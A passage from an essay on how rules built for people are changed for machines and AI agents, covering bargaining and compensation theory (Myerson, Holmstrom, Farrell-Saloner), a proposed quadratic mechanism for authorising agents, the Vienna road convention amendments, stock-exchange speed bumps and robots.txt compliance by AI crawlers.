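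If it is too late for that, the marketplace could run several shopping agents on last year's listings and show each seller how often the agents would have recommended their goods. If the results were accurate, the 10 lucky sellers would switch to supporting the new rule. A full trial of the rule would be harder to pass, because the uncertain sellers could foresee that 59 people would vote to keep it afterwards.

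### Compensation and broken promises

The sellers who gain could also compensate those who lose. If each of the 59 winners pays 0.75, the marketplace collects 44.25 and can give each of the 41 losers about 1.08. Each winner still gains 0.25 and each loser ends up about 0.08 ahead, so everyone should support the change, even under a unanimity rule.

However, the 59 winners will have a majority after the change, so they can vote to stop the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik point out this danger. The uncertain sellers will vote against the change despite the offer if they expect the winners to break their promise.

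Paying before the vote takes effect avoids this problem. The 49 sellers who know they will gain could each put 0.65 into a fund that pays out as soon as the change passes. Each of the 51 uncertain sellers would receive about 0.62, slightly more than their expected loss. The 41 eventual losers would still be about 0.38 worse off, but they would have accepted that risk in exchange for the payment.

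Under majority rule, the 49 also have a cheaper option. They need only two more votes, so they could pay two of the uncertain sellers 0.65 each and give the other 49 uncertain sellers nothing. The change would pass by 51 votes to 49. A marketplace that wants compensation to reach everyone at risk has to write it into the proposal.

### What each side keeps to itself

Compensation is harder when only the parties know how much they would gain or lose, because each has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates this with the sale of a single object. The same numbers also apply to a shop that could admit an operator's agents for a fee.

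Suppose admission costs the shop either 0 or 80, and is worth either 20 or 100 to the operator. Each side knows its own figure and thinks the other's two figures are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their figures and, if the operator's is higher, sets the fee halfway between them.

| Cost to the shop | Value to the operator | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 | 90 |
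| 80 | 20 | No deal |

If the shop's cost is 0 and both sides are honest, the shop expects a fee of 10 or 50, which averages 30. If it claims a cost of 80, it gets 90 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 45, so it does better by lying. The operator has the same incentive to claim that access is worth only 20.

The mediator can make honesty worthwhile, but only by blocking some good deals. In Myerson's best plan, the fee is 20 if the operator reports a low value and 80 if the shop reports a high cost. One in six of these deals fails at random. The fee stays at 50, and the deal always goes ahead, if the shop reports 0 and the operator reports 100. A shop with no cost now expects

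½ × ⅚ × 20 + ½ × 50 ≈ 33.3

from honesty. Claiming a cost of 80 gives it ½ × ⅚ × 80, which is also about 33.3, so it gains nothing by lying. The price of this honesty is that a worthwhile deal fails in one case out of twelve. Myerson shows that no other plan can fail less often, even if the plan allows for lies.

Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result in 1983 about one buyer and one seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. Each value can fall anywhere within a range, the two ranges overlap, and neither value gives any information about the other. Both parties care only about their expected profit and are free to refuse. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider contributes money.

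A deal may be possible if one of these conditions does not hold. If the shop's cost is always below 40 and access is always worth more than 60, the ranges do not overlap and a fixed fee of 50 leaves both sides better off. A government could also subsidise the deal or take away the right to refuse.

The rules could instead give the operator's agents a right to enter at the start, so that the shop has to pay to keep them out. A fixed price of 50 now gives the best result every time. The shop will pay it only if the agents cost it 80, and the operator will accept only if access is worth 20 to it. In every other case, the agents stay, as they should. With other numbers, the shop's veto would be the better starting point, so this is not a general argument for access rights. But it shows that the status quo affects whether a good deal happens as well as who pays for it.

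### What a vote or a refusal reveals

Parties can learn about each other from the vote itself. Suppose somebody proposes replacing Myerson's plan with one in which the fee is 100 if the shop reports a high cost and 0 if the operator reports a low value. Half of these deals fail. A shop with a cost of 80 would gain nothing from the original plan, because the fee only covers its cost, but would expect to gain 5 from the new one. An operator that values access at 20 is in the same position, so both would initially prefer the new plan.

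But a shop with no cost and an operator with a high value both do better under the original plan. If both sides vote for the replacement, each can infer that the cost is 80 and the value is 20, so no deal is worth making under either plan and neither side gets the benefit it expected from the change.

In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) study which rules survive votes of this kind. They call a rule efficient if no other workable rule would be better for every party, whatever each of them privately knows. Parties may unanimously vote to replace even an efficient rule, because each votes with its own information in mind. A rule is durable if the parties would never unanimously vote to replace it, and Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some rules are both efficient and durable. An institution that designs a rule for agents should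 therefore consider whether the parties will still want it once they know their own positions.

Cramton and Palfrey (1990) point out in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* that a refusal can also change what happens under the old rules. Suppose operators vote on whether to let shops inspect their agents' records, and the current rules are worth 10 to one operator while the new ones would be worth 9. If the operator refuses and shops take this as a sign that its agents disguise themselves, some shops will block those agents. If that reduces the value of the current rules to 8, the operator will do better to accept the new ones.

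If a firm refuses to join an agreement limiting how many agents each firm runs, its rivals may conclude that its agents are unusually good and decide not to compete with it. That possibility makes refusing more attractive. So a designer cannot work out who will accept a proposal just by comparing it with how the old rules work today.

### Whether agents could bargain to a solution

AI agents could make these negotiations much cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people could reach an efficient outcome whoever held the rights at the start. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. In the marketplace example, a separate contract between each winner and each loser would take 59 × 41 = 2,419 agreements. That is too many for the sellers to negotiate by hand, but their agents might do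 it in an afternoon.

Reducing the time and expense of bargaining would help most when the parties already know what they stand to gain and lack only the time to negotiate. It would not remove the problem in Myerson's example, where some good deals failed even though the mediator cost nothing. Myerson treats the parties' incentive to hide information as a source of bargaining costs. An agent that serves its principal well may hide the same information.

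Agents might also make hold-outs worse, because they can outwait people in negotiations over rules as easily as in haggling over a price. Buyers sometimes avoid hold-outs by hiding who they are. Disney, in an example from Shahidi and colleagues, bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners could not raise their prices. But a group can't adopt a new rule in secret, because its members have to know what they are accepting.

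Agents are more promising where the hidden information is a fact that somebody can check. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that two parties could commit their agents in advance to ask every permitted question and disclose only the relevant answers. A seller's agent could then prove to a mediator that sales had fallen by 12% without showing rivals the accounts. This would make it harder to claim compensation for invented losses, but it would not reveal how much a shop dislikes dealing with agents, because no record contains that figure.

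### Waiting for others to switch

Sometimes a change stalls because no party wants to go first, even though none objects to it. Suppose ten shops could each install a system for checking agent identifiers, at a cost of 4 per shop. A shop gains 1 for every other shop that installs the system, because operators are more likely to issue identifiers that many shops accept. If all ten install it, each has a net gain of 9 − 4 = 5, but a shop that installs it alone loses 4.

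Each shop's choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If it thinks each of the other nine has a 40% chance of switching, it expects a benefit of 3.6, which does not cover the cost. All ten may then wait, giving up a total gain of 50.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this problem in 1985 for firms choosing a technical standard. If all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch, because the first to move can count on the rest to follow. If they are unsure of each other's preferences, they can end up keeping the old standard even though they would all gain from switching.

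The shops could solve this with a commitment that binds only if enough of them sign. With a threshold of six, each signatory would benefit from at least five others and gain at least 1. If fewer than six signed, none would have to do anything. A shop therefore takes no risk by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. Agents could make such commitments easier to arrange by checking the signatures and installing the system as soon as the sixth arrives.

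Agreement is harder to reach when shops can benefit without signing. Suppose a shared fraud monitor costs 60 and is worth 10 to each of ten shops, whether or not they pay for it. Each shop would like the others to pay. A threshold helps here too. If each shop pledges 6 and gets its money back unless the pledges reach 60, a shop that withdraws stops the purchase, so it saves 6 but loses a monitor worth 10 to it.

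But a shop that expects the others to pledge nothing has no reason to pledge either. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes earlier crowdfunding schemes that fix this by paying a bonus to those who pledged if the target is missed. A bonus of 1 gives each shop a reason to pledge even if it expects the others not to. If all ten pledge, they reach the target and nobody has to pay the bonus.

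A threshold, which makes a change binding only if enough people sign, is much less effective at persuading parties that expect to lose from the change. In the marketplace vote, the 51 uncertain sellers would each still expect to lose 0.61 if the change took effect, so a threshold gives them no reason to sign.

### Who counts as a party

All these examples assume that somebody has already decided whose consent matters. When agents act, a rule can help or hurt several groups that are not equally able to refuse it.

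| Group | How it can be affected | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Their agents get more or less access | Stop using the agent or the site |
| Operators | They have to identify, restrict or insure their agents | Withdraw their agents, or evade the rule |
| Platforms | They gain or lose sales and control | Keep their terms and block agents |
| People who use no agent | They compete with agents for goods and attention | Leave or complain |
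| Outsiders | They bear harm from transactions they took no part in | Usually only through courts or politics |

Counting one more group can turn a net gain into a net loss. Admitting agents gave the 100 sellers a total gain of 18. Suppose 200 shoppers without agents each lose 0.20 because agents reach the best bargains first. The shoppers lose 40 in total, so sellers and shoppers together lose 22. Even unanimous agreement among those deciding on a change doesn't guarantee an overall gain, because people outside the decision may lose more. The two colluding firms in the earlier price-fixing example would both agree to their arrangement at their buyers' expense.

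Voting rules, like ticket limits, should count principals rather than agents. A principal could let an agent vote on her behalf, but if most people used the same model, a single misreading of the proposal could decide the result.

Ostrom's research gives some support for including people in decisions about the rules that affect them. She found that where users had managed an irrigation system, fishery or pasture for generations, most of the people affected by the everyday rules could usually take part in changing them. Users know the local conditions, and they notice when a rule stops working. But these were mostly communities with clear membership, whose members met often. The customers of a large shopping site are strangers who can leave whenever they like, so the finding may not carry over fully.

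Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, argue for public participation in governing agents. They see agents as both participants in a system and part of the rules that shape it, so the usual proposals for controlling agents, such as automated registration and licensing, could leave people with even fewer decisions to make. They want people to set and record each agent's goals and to lead the audits. They also want many separate bodies to make decisions and experiment locally, instead of one central authority.

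Human audits have a strong case where a rule involves a judgment about fairness, which no automated check can settle. But Almeida and colleagues offer little evidence that wider participation produces better rules. Their main example is an Australian government platform where public employees test AI tools, and those employees are only a small part of the public the tools affect. They also don't explain how a larger group would reach agreement. If five groups each have a veto and an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposal, it passes only 33% of the time.

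One answer is to give people a say without giving each group a veto. A marketplace could let shoppers without agents propose rules, see the evidence and elect some of the voting members, who would decide by majority. It could reserve vetoes for groups facing losses that compensation cannot repair.

### Paying to authorise or stop an agent

Chandra and colleagues' *Resourced Authority*, published in August 2026, combines conditional commitments with a vote for the people an agent affects. In each period, those people contribute a special currency either to let the agent run or to stop it. The mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result. Five supporters who each contribute 4 produce

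(√4 + √4 + √4 + √4 + √4)² = 100.

One opponent who contributes 36 produces only 36. The agent can run if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. More net support gives it more computing power, up to a safety limit that contributors cannot raise. If the agent is not allowed to run, contributors get their money back, and those who committed early also get a bonus.

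The square roots favour broad support over a few large contributions, but they also make false names profitable. A supporter who contributes 20 under one name produces a support of 20, while the same money split equally among five names produces 100. Chandra and colleagues assume another system has already verified that each contributor is a different person.

The model also creates its own status quo by requiring a larger margin of support to start an agent than to keep it running. This is meant to stop small changes in support from repeatedly switching the agent on and off. With margins of 50 to start and 20 to continue, an agent whose net support fell from 64 to 30 would keep running, although 30 would not have been enough to start it.

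The voting formula can approve an agent that does more harm than good. If the opponent contributed 36 because the agent would harm her by that amount, and the five supporters would gain only 4 each, letting it run leaves the group worse off by 16 overall. Accepting that loss to limit the influence of wealth is reasonable if she is simply rich, but not if she bears most of the harm. The mechanism can compensate her from a bond posted by the company running the agent, but only if an investigation later confirms the harm.

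So far, the proposal exists only in theory. Its main theorem assumes that participants know how much the agent is worth to one another, which removes the private information that makes Myerson's example difficult. The proposal also leaves open how to stop a persuasive agent from influencing the people who vote on it. Chandra and colleagues consider it suitable for agents like one that allocates a city's electricity, where the affected people are easy to identify and the harm is mostly reversible. They exclude personal assistants because each serves a single principal.

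They also accept that a company would rarely volunteer to let outsiders stop its agent, so they suggest that a regulator could require the scheme or a cooperative could adopt it for its own agents. To make joining worthwhile, they would cap a company's liability at the size of its bond as long as the company stays within the authorised limits.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing damage of 500. The company expects to pay 50 outside the scheme and 10 inside it, where a bond of 100 caps its liability, so it will join if it values the control it gives up at less than 40. But if the damage occurs, the victims receive at most 100 from the company and have to bear the other 400 or recover it elsewhere. If courts would award only 100 anyway, the cap is worth nothing to the company. Legislators would then have to strengthen liability before the scheme could attract anyone, and the companies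 that benefit from weak liability would have good reason to oppose that change.

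## How rules were changed for machines on roads, exchanges and the web

Self-driving cars, trading programs and web crawlers entered systems with rules written for people before AI agents did, and each prompted attempts to change those rules. The results varied widely, largely because the parties had different ways to refuse.

| | Roads | US stock exchanges | The web |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the old rule assumed | A person controls every vehicle | A tiny advantage in speed is worth little | A few search engines visit pages and send readers back |
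| Who has to agree | Governments in the treaty, though silence counts as agreement | The exchange that wants a new design, and its regulator | Each website and each crawler's operator |
| Main proposal | Treat some automated systems as satisfying the need for a driver | Trade in batches, or delay orders slightly | Let sites state how AI companies may use their pages |
| Result so far | Amendments in force since 2016 and 2022 | A few short delays, but trading remains continuous | Requests that operators can ignore |

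### A driver in every vehicle

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic gives countries common traffic rules, partly so that people can drive across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the convention defines a driver as a person. Motor Law (2017), a legal blog, quotes a further requirement that drivers "at all times be able to control" their vehicles or guide their animals.

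Driver assistance raised doubts about whether the driver was in control, such as when a car braked by itself, before anyone sold a driverless car. In 2013, the carmakers' international association, OICA, proposed wording to settle these doubts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013).

The amendment that followed took effect on 23 March 2016. It kept the sentence about control but added that a vehicle system satisfies that requirement if it complies with United Nations vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* (2016). Motor Law took this to permit cars that drive themselves under some conditions. But the amendment changed only what counted as control. The vehicle still needed a driver, so the legal status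 of an empty car remained doubtful.

In July 2020, Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed Article 34 bis to give countries more legal certainty, according to UNECE (2020), the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations. Under the article, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules for vehicles and with the country's own laws on how such vehicles operate. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis, including steering, watching the road and signalling.

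By using the word "deemed", governments avoided redefining the software as a driver, which would have required them to decide how it could hold a licence, pay a fine or help an injured cyclist. Each country can instead decide who takes over a driver's duties, as the UK's Department for Transport (2021) explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*.

The article also applies only in the country whose rules the system follows. The sponsors' memorandum, printed in UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020), notes that one country's decision to allow automated driving does not require any other country to accept or prevent it. A government that disliked driverless cars therefore lost almost nothing by letting the amendment pass.

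### Acceptance by silence

The convention's amendment procedure made agreement easier still. The United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. Any party can propose an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General sends to all the others.
2. The parties have twelve months to accept it, reject it or ask for a conference.
3. If fewer than one-third reject it or ask for a conference, all the parties together count as having accepted it.
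4. Six months later, it takes effect for everyone except the parties that rejected it or asked for a conference.

The Secretary-General sent out Article 34 bis on 14 January 2021, and it took effect on 14 July 2022. About 85 countries belonged to the convention twelve months after the article was sent out. By then, only Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had accepted it in writing, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, the treaty's official status record.

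If the convention had required two-thirds of the parties to accept in writing, the amendment would have needed 57 letters and would have failed with four. Under the actual procedure, 29 objections were needed to stop it. Governments with the same views could have produced either outcome, because most don't respond to most letters about road traffic and the two procedures treat silence differently.

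An objector can also protect itself without blocking everyone else. In 1993, Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a Polish proposal about who gives way when a car joins a motorway. Norway preferred its "zip-fastener" principle, under which cars merge in turn. The rest of Poland's amendments took effect anyway, and the three countries kept their own rule. Because they had no veto, they could not demand something from the others in return for their consent.

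The proposal had been discussed a good deal beforehand, which makes governments' silence stronger evidence of consent, although some may not have read it. The UN's road safety forum had adopted a non-binding resolution on automated vehicles in 2018 and agreed the text of Article 34 bis in September 2020. The Department for Transport reported that parties had already indicated there that they would accept it. Silence is much weaker evidence of agreement when a company emails new terms to millions of customers who took no part in writing them.

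### Countries outside the convention

The convention now has 91 parties, but the United States, Canada, Japan and China are not among them. Spain, Mexico and South Korea signed it without ratifying it. Many of the countries outside it, including the United States and Japan, belong to the older 1949 Geneva convention, which also requires a driver.

The official record of that older text shows no amendment for automated driving, though driverless taxis carry passengers in San Francisco. The United Nations lists proposals from 2015 and 2016 to change two of the text's articles, but records no acceptance of them.

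These countries have mostly relied on interpreting the old wording broadly. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) that the 1949 requirement is probably met if a person can intervene. That interpretation works well for a car with somebody behind the wheel, but less well for an empty taxi, where the person would have to be in a remote control centre. The British Department for Transport goes further, maintaining that both conventions were already flexible enough and that Article 34 bis merely clarifies the position.

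If the British reading is right, the amendment was hardly necessary. But a reading is easier to reverse than a treaty article, and courts in other countries don't have to accept it. The eight sponsors evidently thought certainty was worth the 18 months, and it probably is for a carmaker that has to decide today whether to invest in a vehicle without a steering wheel.

### The 2026 vehicle regulations

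Article 34 bis depends on technical rules for the vehicles, and until recently no international rule covered a system that does all the driving. In June 2026, a UNECE forum filled the gap with two texts, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. The first is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country puts this regulation into effect through its own rulemaking.

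The voting rules differ too. According to the European Commission (2025), the forum adopts regulations under the 1958 agreement by a qualified majority, but those under the 1998 agreement need a consensus of the parties present and voting. The second text therefore needed, and received, the support of both the United States and China.

One reason may be that the texts contain few fixed tests for a country to object to. They rely mostly on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, record safety data in the vehicle and report on its performance after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road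 for driverless vehicles* (2026).

This approach leaves so much to interpretation that two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the car is good enough. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum planned to discuss a guidance document in November 2026 and vote on it in March 2027.

In May, a representative of the group Sentient Futures asked the negotiators to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the negotiators postponed the issue until July, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

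Changing one sentence in the treaty was only a small part of the work, because old vehicle regulations also made assumptions about people. A rule about where to place a control, for example, makes little sense in a car without a driver. The forum therefore adopted 92 related amendments in the same month, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

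The regulation under the 1958 agreement was still pending in early December 2026. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to respond. Here too, silence counts as agreement, so the regulation, provisionally number 185, fails only if more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. A country that objects does not have to apply it.

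### Ships without a crew

Rules for autonomous ships have changed more slowly than those for cars. A territorial exemption like Article 34 bis is of limited use to a cargo ship, which has to enter foreign ports, so national permissions have mostly helped trials and coastal vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, finished reviewing its treaties in 2021 and found that terms such as "master" and "crew" first needed a common meaning. Its working groups later agreed that an autonomous ship should still have a human master, who need not be on board. Under a timetable from December 2024, the IMO planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The amendment procedure hardly explains the delay, because the IMO's main safety treaty also treats silence as acceptance for most technical changes. The harder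 problem is getting many countries to accept the same rules, which cars could start without.

### Why exchanges keep the race for speed

Any stock exchange could have proposed to end the race for speed, without a treaty amendment, by adopting the frequent batch auctions described earlier, which collect orders for a fraction of a second and then trade them at one price. Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim explain in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) why exchanges have little reason to do so.

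Budish, Lee and Shim begin their argument with two features of the American stock market. Almost any listed share can be traded on almost any exchange, and regulation generally prevents an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Traders can therefore move easily between exchanges, so an exchange that raises its trading fee quickly loses business. They estimate that the average fee is only about a hundredth of a cent per share.

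Only Nasdaq can sell its fastest data feed or space for a server beside its computers. A firm that wants to trade fastest on Nasdaq has to buy both from Nasdaq, however cheap they are elsewhere. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three largest exchange groups earned close to $1 billion from such products in 2018. Batch auctions would make most of that speed worthless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four exchanges each earn 100 a year from speed products and nothing from trading fees. If one of them switches to batch auctions, dealers there no longer lose money to faster firms, so they can offer better prices. Investors move their trades to that exchange, and it can charge a fee that brings in 150. After a year, the other three copy the design. Competition pushes fees back to zero, and nobody buys speed products any more.

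An exchange that considered only the first year would switch, because it would earn 150 instead of 100. Over five years, however, it would earn 150 in total by switching and 500 by staying put, as long as the others stayed put too. Each exchange can see this, so none of them switches. Like the two firms with a price of 55, they don't need to discuss it.

A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, but it must pay to start up. If starting up costs 200 and rivals copy the design after a year, the newcomer earns 150 and loses 50 overall. If a regulator banned copying for two years, it would earn 300 and make a profit of 100. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that a modest intervention of this kind, or help with start-up costs, might be enough for a new exchange to enter with the design. A regulator could also require all exchanges to use it.

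Exchanges deny that they make their money from a race for speed. They argue that trading and data are joint products, so comparing the price of one with its cost is misleading. This argument could justify charging a fair amount for data, but it doesn't give exchanges a reason to want less demand for speed. The weaker part of the theory is its prediction that batch auctions would attract investors so quickly. There is little direct evidence because no large American exchange has tried replacing its continuous market with batch auctions.

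The change is much easier for a market with one dominant exchange, as in Taiwan. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched the whole market to continuous trading. Budish and his colleagues recommend the opposite change, but no rival exchange could undermine Taiwan's decision by keeping the old design.

### The disputes over speed bumps

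A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay that requires a much smaller change to an exchange than batch auctions do. The best-known one is used by IEX, which delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a coil of fibre-optic cable. During the delay, IEX's own computers can update certain orders whose prices follow the wider market. If a share's price rises elsewhere, IEX can raise the price of a waiting sell order before a fast firm's attempt to buy at the old price gets through the coil. The delay is 35 to 70 times as long as the typical London race, which lasts 5 to 10 microseconds.

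When IEX applied to become an exchange, the dispute was over the word "immediately". American rules from 2005 forbid others to trade at prices worse than those an exchange displays, but only if traders can access the displayed prices immediately. Established exchanges and the trading firm Citadel objected that IEX's deliberate delay prevented immediate access.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved IEX in June 2016. It interpreted "immediate" to allow a deliberate delay too small to frustrate the purpose of the rule, and its staff treated anything under a millisecond as small enough. The rule dated from a time when the choice was mostly between computers and people on a trading floor, who could take many seconds to answer. By that standard, IEX's delay of a third of a millisecond was easily immediate. The SEC could enforce this reading because every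 American exchange has to follow its rules.

Delays that apply only to some traders have had more trouble winning approval. In 2019, the exchange operator Cboe proposed a four-millisecond delay on one of its exchanges for orders that would trade against an existing offer, while letting dealers change their offers without delay. This would protect dealers directly, but it could also let them display attractive prices and withdraw them as soon as somebody tried to accept. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the plan was free of unfair discrimination.

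Six months later, the SEC approved a different IEX design, the D-Limit order. Anyone can use it, and it moves to a less aggressive price when IEX's formula predicts that the market is about to change. Citadel Securities sued, arguing among other things that the order would harm ordinary investors whose trades arrived just as the price moved. A federal appeals court upheld the approval in July 2022.

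Unlike the road amendment, a speed bump needed only one regulator's consent, but the exchange had to justify each design in detail, and competitors could object and then sue. Approval did not oblige any other exchange to follow. IEX still handles only a few per cent of American share trading, so most of the market runs as it did before. The SEC can change the rules for everybody, but it has mostly decided whether individual exchanges may experiment.

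### What robots.txt can ask for

The web has no equivalent of the SEC. In 1994, the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, the kind of file eBay used to reserve its checkout for human users. In this file, a site owner lists the parts of the site that a particular crawler (a program that visits pages automatically), or every crawler, should avoid. A compliant crawler reads the file before anything else on the site.

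The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, did not publish a formal version of the robots.txt rules until September 2022. *RFC 9309* states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores the file still gets the page unless the site blocks it by other means.

The arrangement worked tolerably for decades because search engines and websites depended on each other. A search engine that annoyed website owners would lose pages from its results, and a website that excluded Google would lose visitors. A crawler that collects text to train an AI model sends few visitors in return, so website owners have more reason to refuse it and its operator has less reason to comply.

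The file also specifies only where a crawler may go. A newspaper may want its articles in search results but not in a training dataset, and it can express this only if the operator uses separate names for the two purposes. OpenAI does, with one crawler for training and another for search. Google offers a name that sites can block to refuse training for its Gemini models, but blocking that name does not keep articles out of the AI summaries in Google Search. A site also has to know each name in advance, so its list may miss crawlers launched after the list was written.

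### How often crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran one of the better tests of whether bots follow robots.txt in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. Over 40 days, they changed the robots.txt instructions on their university's websites and tracked the responses of 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots were less likely to comply when the instructions were stricter. Some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file at all, which has the same effect on a website as reading the instructions and ignoring them.

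TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 3.3% of AI bot requests in the last quarter of 2024 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was about 13%. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about this, and its customers are not typical websites. Part of the increase could also come from publishers banning more bots, since a bot would then break more rules without changing its behavior.

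Both measurements are less reliable for crawlers that hide their identity. In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files excluded all bots, then asked Perplexity's search service about them. The service still gave details of their contents. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of posing as an ordinary Chrome browser when a site blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

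Perplexity says in its documentation that the program it uses to fetch pages on a user's behalf generally ignores robots.txt, because a person asked for the page. This reasoning has some force, since nobody expects a browser to check the file before opening a link. But an agent that reads 200 pages to answer one question puts roughly the same load on websites as a small crawler, and its user sees none of the advertising. The robots.txt standard was written for automatic programs that follow links, and it is unclear how it applies to an agent that follows them at a user's request.

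### The attempt to write a better signal

In early 2025, the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences. One of its two documents is meant to define a vocabulary of uses that a site can allow or refuse, and the other to explain how to attach those choices to a page or a robots.txt file. A newspaper could then allow search and refuse training for all crawlers at once, instead of naming each one.

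The group missed its August 2025 deadline for finishing both documents. The IETF works by rough consensus, so the chairs look for general agreement and unanswered serious objections instead of counting votes. A determined minority can prolong a discussion for a long time even when it cannot block a document. Late in 2025, participants still disagreed about what the categories should cover.

| Question | What many publishers want | What many AI and search companies want |
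|---|---|---|
| Does refusing AI cover answers as well as training? | Yes, because an answer can replace a visit to the site | A narrower choice, mainly about training |
| Are AI summaries part of search? | No, so that a site can stay in search without them | Yes, because modern search uses AI throughout |
| How broad should a refusal be? | Broad enough to include uses nobody has thought of yet | Precise, so that it does not catch translation or tools for blind readers |

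The dispute about search is the hardest to settle by better drafting. If the standard let sites stay in search results but refuse summaries, a search company that honoured the choice would have to offer a product with gaps. If the standard treated search and summaries as a single use, publishers would have to accept the summaries or disappear from search. Each definition moves money from one group to the other, so this technical dispute is partly the bargaining problem described in the previous section.

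A finished standard would make refusals clear enough that an operator could no longer claim to have misunderstood one. But the working group's task excludes enforcement, so an AI company that obeyed a refusal would still give up pages that a less scrupulous rival could take.

Governments can set rules for how AI companies use publishers' content without getting every publisher and AI company to agree. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but EU law separately requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. In January 2026, Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries.

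### Which techniques need a central authority

The road treaty could treat silence as acceptance without an authority that had power over governments, but only because the governments had agreed to this decades earlier, in what Ostrom would call a collective-choice rule. The procedure also needed a trusted official to send out the text, keep the deadline and record objections. Shops that wanted to adopt a common agent identifier this way would first have to set up a similar procedure, and each shop would have to actively agree to join it.

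Under the 2022 standard, a crawler may visit any page of a site that has no robots.txt file, so silence counts as permission. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 websites would refuse AI training if asked, but only 200 of those know how to write the file. Crawlers that obey every instruction can still take pages from 800 sites, including 400 that would have refused. If silence meant refusal, the same crawlers could use at most the 400 sites that have no objection, and probably fewer because some of those would never get around to giving permission. Silence is a much weaker sign of consent from a blogger who may not know how to write the file than from a foreign ministry with a year to reply.

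Reinterpreting an old term is the quickest way to change a rule because it requires no vote, but how widely the new meaning applies depends on who adopts it. The SEC's reading of "immediate" applied to every American exchange, while the British reading of the 1949 convention settled the matter only for Britain. When there is no authority to decide, each side tends to choose the meaning that suits it. Perplexity's view that a user's agent is not a crawler binds no one else, and websites are free to block the agent.

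Only someone with the authority to do so can grant an exemption, but that authority can be quite local. Under Article 34 bis, each government decides for its own roads, so other countries can watch the results before they decide. A single marketplace can likewise let identified agents search without waiting for its competitors. Exemptions work badly when the machine has to cross boundaries all the time. Autonomous ships have this problem, and shopping agents would have it if every site set different terms.

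Regulation from above depends entirely on a central authority, and it is the only one of these techniques that can impose a loss on an unwilling party. It is therefore the most promising remedy for the exchanges, where the parties with the power to propose a better design profit from the present one. Mistakes are also more harmful, since a bad rule would apply everywhere at once. A regulator that doubted the case for batch auctions could first require them for a limited group of shares and compare trading costs with those of similar shares.

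Robots.txt could spread across the web without anyone's permission because it is a voluntary signal. Such signals work well when both sides gain from cooperation, as search engines and websites did, but poorly when one side can take what it wants and give nothing back. A legislature can still build on a signal that already exists. The EU's code could rely on robots.txt because many websites were already using it to refuse AI companies in a form crawlers could read.

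## Adding new rules without amending the old ones

When the parties to a rule set refuse to change it, a designer can sometimes add new rules alongside it. One option is an opt-in layer, a set of extra rules that binds only those who choose to join, so nobody else has to agree to it. Another is a separate system in which only agents take part.

### A mediator that players can ignore

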